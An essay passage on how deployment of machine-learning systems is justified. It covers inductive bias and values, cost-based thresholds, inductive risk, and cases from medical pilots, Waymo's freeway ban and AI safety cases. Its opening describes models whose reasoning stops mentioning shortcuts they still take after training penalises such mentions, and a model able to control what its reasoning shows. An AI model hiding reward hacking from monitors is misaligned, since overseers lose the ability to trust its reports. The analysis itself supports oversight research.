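Anyone who counted only the mentions of shortcuts would have seen a large improvement, even though shortcuts became more common. Bayes' rule gives a rough measure of how much evidence the training destroyed. Suppose half of all solutions involve a shortcut, and the model never mentions a shortcut it hasn't taken. If the reasoning didn't mention a shortcut, the probability that the model had taken one would have been 10% at the start of the run and 27% by the end.

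The remedy is to keep some signs out of training, as testers do with images. Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Engineers then give up a direct way to correct behaviour they can see. Even a sign that nobody has trained on may be weak evidence. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what appears in its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist.

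This problem is most serious for reliabilists, who admit the widest range of signs. A held-out test avoids it as long as the test images stay out of training. Regret bounds also avoid it if the hospital calculates losses from the patients' true diagnoses, but not if it uses some convenient sign instead.

### Whether an inductive bias is a value judgement

If data can't determine the choice of an inductive bias, something else has to. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argued in 2024 that social and political values inevitably influence that choice, so even an idealised learning algorithm could not be free of them.

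Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument, which starts from the premise that every learner needs assumptions that the evidence doesn't supply. Defenders of value-free science can reply that these assumptions need only reflect epistemic values, which are standards for pursuing truth. Thomas Kuhn's list of such values includes accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Johnson denies that anyone can separate epistemic values from social ones, and gives two reasons drawn from Helen Longino.

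One reason is that people need to justify choosing one standard over another. Longino points out that if accepted theories have made gender invisible, requiring consistency with them helps to keep it invisible, even though that standard sounds purely epistemic. Feminists therefore have a political reason to prefer novel theories. The other reason is that a standard can contain social assumptions. Johnson's example is a sleeping drug that reached the market after trials that ignored differences between men's and women's metabolisms. Treating the male body as typical was a kind of simplicity, and it led women to take doses that were too high.

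Ravit Dotan had reached a similar conclusion from the no-free-lunch theorems in 2021. Without assumptions about the problem, we can't use accuracy to choose between hypotheses. Any other epistemic standard would then need a justification that doesn't rely on accuracy, and Dotan thinks non-epistemic values are natural candidates to provide it.

Sterkenburg thinks both arguments are too quick. An inductive bias can be a factual belief about the subject, which is not obviously a value. A chemist who believes that every crystalline substance has one characteristic form can examine one sample of a salt and infer the form of all the others. Engineers can similarly choose a class of functions because they expect it to contain an accurate one. Their motive is accuracy, even though the data alone did not determine their choice.

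Perhaps nobody can justify such beliefs in a way that would satisfy Hume. But social values can't justify them that way either, or they would solve the problem of induction. Johnson suggests that people must stop justifying their assumptions at some point, and that where they stop is a practical decision. Sterkenburg finds this natural but replies that it presupposes a view of justification on which designers have to make such a decision. General rules such as ERM and Bayes' rule are different, because theorists have given epistemic arguments for them that engineers in any social setting can use.

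Sterkenburg still accepts much of the conclusion, because epistemic reasons never determine every detail of a working program. LeCun and colleagues could not train their network directly on the number of misread digits, because their method requires a loss that changes smoothly. They used squared error instead, which was convenient but not clearly the best choice for accuracy. Theorists assume i.i.d. data partly because it makes the mathematics easier. Designers must now also choose between following the classical advice about simple classes and aiming for benign interpolation. Sterkenburg concludes that epistemic reasons are real and do not reduce to social values, that non-epistemic judgements are also inevitable, and that Johnson's argument is "not fully successful".

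Most of these examples concern convenience, and Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience is one of the ethical and social values Johnson has in mind. He also concedes that the learning algorithm is hard to separate from earlier decisions in which social aims plainly matter, such as which problem to solve and how to measure error.

The sleeping drug case seems to fit Sterkenburg's view better than Johnson's. The assumption that the same dose suited both sexes was a false factual claim, and a trial comparing men with women could have shown this. Values may explain why nobody checked. Engineers who have mostly adult X-rays might similarly assume that pneumonia looks the same in children. That assumption is also factual, but whether to release the program before testing the assumption depends on what the program's mistakes would do to the children.

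## What each account asks of a deployment decision

A person can be justified in believing a program's output without knowing what to do about it. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) discusses a neural network from Stanford that uses health records to predict which patients will die within three to twelve months. Even if its predictions are reliable, a doctor still has to decide whether telling a patient would respect the patient's dignity or only disrupt the time that is left. Neither greater accuracy nor an explanation of how the network reached its prediction would settle this.

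### A threshold set by costs

The pneumonia program gives a numerical example of the same problem. Suppose it gives a patient a 10% probability of pneumonia. A radiologist has good reason to believe that this patient doesn't have pneumonia, since nine in ten such patients don't. But whether to treat the patient also depends on how harmful it would be to leave pneumonia untreated or to treat someone who doesn't have it.

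Let p be the probability of pneumonia. Count a false alarm as one unit of harm and a missed pneumonia as 20. Treating the patient is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected harm is 1 − p. Sending the patient home has an expected harm of 20p. Treatment is therefore the better choice when

1 − p < 20p, which means p > 1/21, or about 4.8%.

The hospital should treat the patient with the 10% probability, even though that patient is probably healthy. More generally, if a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(k + 1). It is 50% when the two mistakes are equally bad and about 1% when a miss is 100 times worse.

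Counting errors can therefore favour the wrong policy. In the held-out test, the program flagged 400 of 2,000 patients, 60 of them wrongly, and missed 40 who had pneumonia. The total harm is 60 + (40 × 20) = 860. Suppose another 380 patients had outputs between 4.8% and 50%, and 30 of them had pneumonia. Flagging these patients too would add 350 false alarms and prevent 30 misses. The error rate would rise from 5% to 21%, but the harm would fall to 610.

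All this assumes that the probabilities are accurate, so that about one in ten patients with an output of 10% really has pneumonia. A program can meet this condition at one hospital and fail it at another, even if pneumonia looks the same at both. In the images that Zech and colleagues studied, the rate of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. Suppose a program is accurate at the higher rate but is used at a hospital with the lower one. By Bayes' rule, the real odds of pneumonia there are only about 0.023 times the odds the program gives. An output of 50% then corresponds to a real probability of 2.3%, and the hospital should raise its cut-off for treatment from 4.8% to 68%. Otherwise it would treat many patients unnecessarily. The ranking measure that Zech and colleagues used wouldn't reveal the problem, because the program would still rank the patients in the same order.

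### How much evidence the stakes demand

A hospital also has to decide whether it has enough evidence to start using the program. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong the evidence should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want far more confidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

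The argument for the second hospital has the same structure as the calculation for a single patient. Let q be the probability that the program would do more harm than good there. If deploying a harmful program is 50 times as bad as delaying a useful one, the hospital should deploy it only if q is below 1/51, or about 2%. If a radiologist will check every output, deploying a harmful program might be only twice as bad as delaying a useful one, and the hospital could deploy it if q is below one third. Neither threshold has any particular connection to the customary 95% confidence level.

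To be 95% confident that a serious error affects fewer than 1 in 100 patients, a hospital needs about 300 cases without one. It needs about 3,000 to show the same for fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients, and about 30,000 for fewer than 1 in 10,000.

Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to people who know the consequences of a mistake. This seems to suit a program that outputs probabilities, and it correctly separates how likely a mistake is from how much it matters. But somebody still has to accept that the probabilities are accurate at this hospital, and accepting this too soon could harm patients. Rudner had already made a similar point, that assigning a probability means accepting a hypothesis about how probable something is.

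Only the Bayesian justification for relying on a model provides a value for q, and that value depends on someone's prior. Managers who have only the error bar from a held-out test must add their own judgement.

### Moral justification

Smart and colleagues' *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people who adopt machine learning are implicitly reliabilists, because they can't follow how a model works and trust it because it is usually right. The paper accepts reliability as a justification for belief. An expert birdwatcher, for example, can know that a bird is a flycatcher without being able to describe how the brain recognised it.

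Smart and colleagues don't think reliability is enough when a decision could change the course of someone's life. One of their examples is COMPAS, an American program that scores how likely prisoners are to reoffend, which officials use when deciding whom to release. The scores might be accurate on average, but a prisoner can't tell the program about circumstances that make their case different. Smart and colleagues hold that a morally justified decision must be open to challenge and to new information, and that someone must answer for it. Since a model can't meet these requirements, they recommend surrounding it with a "wrapper" of human procedures that can.

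Babic and colleagues distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John suspects that he has a disease that spreads through blood, and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it. His wish for a test explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since a doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk. Tools such as LIME are meant to provide something like a motivating reason, but they don't, because they only imitate the model after it has produced its output. Babic and colleagues think that people affected by a decision are owed normative reasons instead.

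They support this with two cases. The first is a hypothetical algorithm, simple and transparent, that ranks patients for organ transplants by accepted medical factors but cuts the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car by a tenth. Understanding this algorithm would make people trust it less. The second is paracetamol. Nobody fully understands how it relieves pain, but people trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee drugs. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model they can't explain if it is reliable and there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes benefits and harms.

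They leave open which moral theory should provide that justification and exactly when people are entitled to one. They think a patient might claim a justification as a right when scarce organs are allocated. For some less sensitive decisions, it could be available on request. A firm that trades shares by algorithm needn't justify each trade.

A reliabilist can accept most of this, since reliabilism was never meant to settle when to act on a belief. Durán counts maintenance and social practices towards a system's reliability, so appeals and audits that uncover errors could be part of a reliable system. Moral justification also depends on reliability, because nobody can defend how a program's harms are distributed without knowing roughly how often it errs and for whom.

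This reply divides the work sensibly, but it doesn't show that accountability is a kind of reliability. Someone whose pneumonia the program missed is owed an answer, even if answering such complaints never lowers the error rate. The ratio of 20 to 1 also needs a moral defence, because no theory of learning determines what it should be, and a patient who reacts badly to antibiotics might reasonably want a different ratio.

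Babic and colleagues' conclusion is less helpful at the second hospital, where nobody yet knows whether the program is reliable and an explanation tool might help staff find out.

### Permission at the second hospital

The table lists what each account would permit if the second hospital had only the program and the first hospital's test results, what its staff would have to monitor, and what should make them stop using the program.

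| Justification | What it permits | What to monitor | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee relative to a class | Nothing until engineers train on the hospital's own images | Whether scanners and patients stay the same | When the source changes |
| Regret bound | A pool of programs, reweighted after each patient | The true diagnosis of every patient | When diagnoses no longer arrive, or the whole pool does badly |
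| Bayesian coherence | Use if it lowers expected harm, given the managers' beliefs | Whether results match the predicted probabilities | When the updated beliefs no longer favour use |
| Reliabilism | Use on patients for whom the indicators support reliability | The indicators, and any serious error | When an indicator fails or no longer applies |
| Held-out test | Nothing until the program passes a local test | Fresh samples of patients | When errors exceed a limit fixed in advance |

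The hospital can satisfy several of these accounts at once by running the program silently for a while. Doctors would work as before without seeing the outputs, and staff would later compare the outputs with the diagnoses. The results would serve as a local test and a reliability indicator, give Bayesians evidence to update on, and give a forecaster the losses it needs to set its weights. The trial wouldn't show how doctors behave once they see the outputs, so the hospital would have to study that separately.

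Once the program is in use, misses are harder to monitor than false alarms. Flagged patients get further tests, which reveal the false alarms, but unflagged patients may just go home. In the held-out test, 40 of the 1,600 unflagged patients had pneumonia, or 2.5%. A hospital that followed up only flagged patients would find the false alarms, each counted as a loss of one unit, and overlook the misses, each counted as a loss of 20. It also needs to follow up a random sample of unflagged patients.

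Even good monitoring takes time to detect a change. Suppose the hospital checks 50 randomly chosen patients a month and suspends the program if it was wrong on six or more. If the true error rate stays at 5%, this rule will cause an unnecessary suspension about once every two years. If a new scanner doubles the error rate to 10%, the rule has a 38% chance of catching the change each month, so the program will stay in use for two to three more months on average. Checking more patients would shorten the delay. Setting the limit in advance also prevents managers from explaining away a bad month. Smart and colleagues also advise people who rely on a model's record to keep checking that it still fits the population it serves.

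### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health launched a pilot in Utah in which an app scans a patient's face, collects their medical history and can prescribe acne treatment without a doctor's visit. The company will loosen physicians' review in three stages, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
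|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians must approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect |

To move to the next stage, the company must meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. It also needs the state's written approval.

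The main justification here is a test on real patients, with physicians' judgement as the standard. The test cases come from the people the app is meant to serve, so the pilot largely avoids the second hospital's problem. But 100 patients are too few to justify much confidence. Assuming one prescription per patient, an app that physicians would agree with 93% of the time in the long run has a 29% chance of reaching the 95% target, and one with a long-run rate of 90% has a 6% chance.

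The target for adverse events is even weaker. If no serious events occur among 100 patients, we can rule out only rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. If none occur among 500, we can rule out rates above 0.6%. In the first stage, physicians can also stop a dangerous prescription before it reaches the patient, so a clean record partly reflects their skill.

Agreement with physicians depends on which physicians one asks, as an earlier Utah pilot illustrates. Doctronic's AI system handles renewals of existing prescriptions in the pilot. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of its renewal decisions, and that agreement rose to 97% after a second physician's review. The system would therefore have met a 95% target only after the second review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*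 notes that the sample was small and that the company's own physicians supplied the data, though the state has begun an independent review. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern. Officials replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

Low stakes make up for some of the weakness in the acne pilot's evidence. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the app may prescribe only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne and must refer severe cases to a doctor. A wrong cream usually does far less harm than a missed pneumonia, so by the inductive-risk argument the state can accept weaker evidence. By the same reasoning, each stage of the pilot should require stronger evidence than the last, because a bad app can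 do little damage while two physicians check every prescription but more as the checks loosen. The agreement target stays at 95%, so the evidence gets stronger only because the number of patients behind that figure grows.

Some experts Sunil cites want prescribing systems to meet standards comparable to those for human doctors. That is reasonable for a system that could prescribe any drug. An app with one task and a few mild treatments needs a narrower test, because nobody relies on it for anything else.

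The third stage may be the hardest to defend. Reviewing every side effect won't reveal a patient whose rash the app misclassified as acne and who had no side effects but didn't improve. Suppose this happens to five of 1,000 patients in a month. A random 10% sample has a 59% chance of missing all five. If the error continues at the same rate, three months of samples still have about a 21% chance of missing every such case.

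The pilot also includes some of what Smart and colleagues ask for. Patients can message a physician at any time, so they have someone to dispute a prescription with. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to monitor risks and bars it from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the app's outputs cause. The state explicitly declines to endorse the technology. Its permission lasts twelve months, so the company will need an extension to continue, even if nothing goes wrong.

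### Driverless cars on freeways

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, relies on a comparison with human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's claim that its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been. These figures imply about 185 such crashes for Waymo over 271 million miles, compared with 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but a poor choice of comparison could explain it. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, cautions that the result depends on the method. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed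 68% less often than human drivers*.

This strong record resembles Corfield's performance relative to rivals, but it comes from observation rather than a theorem. A reliabilist would count it as a history of success. Even so, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, calling their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, also reports other incursions into work zones and one car's attempt to pass a police traffic break.

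Both judgements can be right, because they concern different ranges of cases. The 82% is an average over all kinds of driving, in which active closures must be a tiny share, and it covers only crashes that injure someone. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's statement that the incidents led to no collisions or injuries. If so, they didn't affect the 82%. A car could regularly enter closures and keep an excellent injury record until it hit a road worker.

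These incidents are much like the serious but statistically insignificant errors that worried Humphreys. Durán advised checking whether such an error returns, and this one had. However, three cars at one closure are weaker evidence than three separate failures, since they probably ran the same software and faced the same signs. Shared software also increases the danger, because one fault can send every car in a fleet the same way, whereas when one human driver misreads a closure, others usually don't.

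The ban may cause injuries if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often on freeways. The overall figure can't settle this, since the cars might be much safer than human drivers on ordinary stretches of freeway and more dangerous near road crews. A regulator who can't yet estimate either effect has to decide whether it would be worse to ban the cars wrongly or to allow them wrongly.

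California withdrew permission only where the evidence had failed and left the rest of the permit in place. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and paused it in all five, which was more than the order required. This was sensible if the fault was in software that the cars share, because a closure in Phoenix could then expose it too. Tests on many kinds of closure, including ones the engineers hadn't planned for, would be a much better reason to lift the restriction than a few million more miles without a crash.

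### Limited capabilities and safety cases

Developers of the most capable language models face a harder version of the problem, because the errors they fear most may be too rare or too well hidden to count. Anthropic claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that their developers did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed this claim in its 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

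An argument from limited capabilities puts an upper bound on the harm a model could do if it is unreliable, but doesn't show that it is reliable. Restricting the Utah app to creams similarly limits the damage from a bad prescription. Such an argument can be a good reason to permit a model's use, but it stops holding as capabilities grow, so people who rely on it have to keep measuring what models can do. Those measurements must also be able to reveal a problem. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, so the claim of low risk had not passed what Mayo calls a severe test.

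OpenAI now requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Like Utah's stages, these reviews allow wider use only as the evidence improves.

A safety case can include one or more of the justifications. One for the pneumonia program might combine a local test, a limit on which scanners staff may use and a rule that a radiologist reads every unflagged image from the emergency ward. Whoever writes the case has to state what it depends on, and therefore what to monitor. If the case for a research model depends on the model being unable to reach the internet, evidence that it has done so immediately removes the justification, however well the model has behaved until then. Someone must then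 be able to act on that evidence. OpenAI reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A hospital can switch off its pneumonia program just as quickly, provided it still has enough radiologists to read the X-rays without it.
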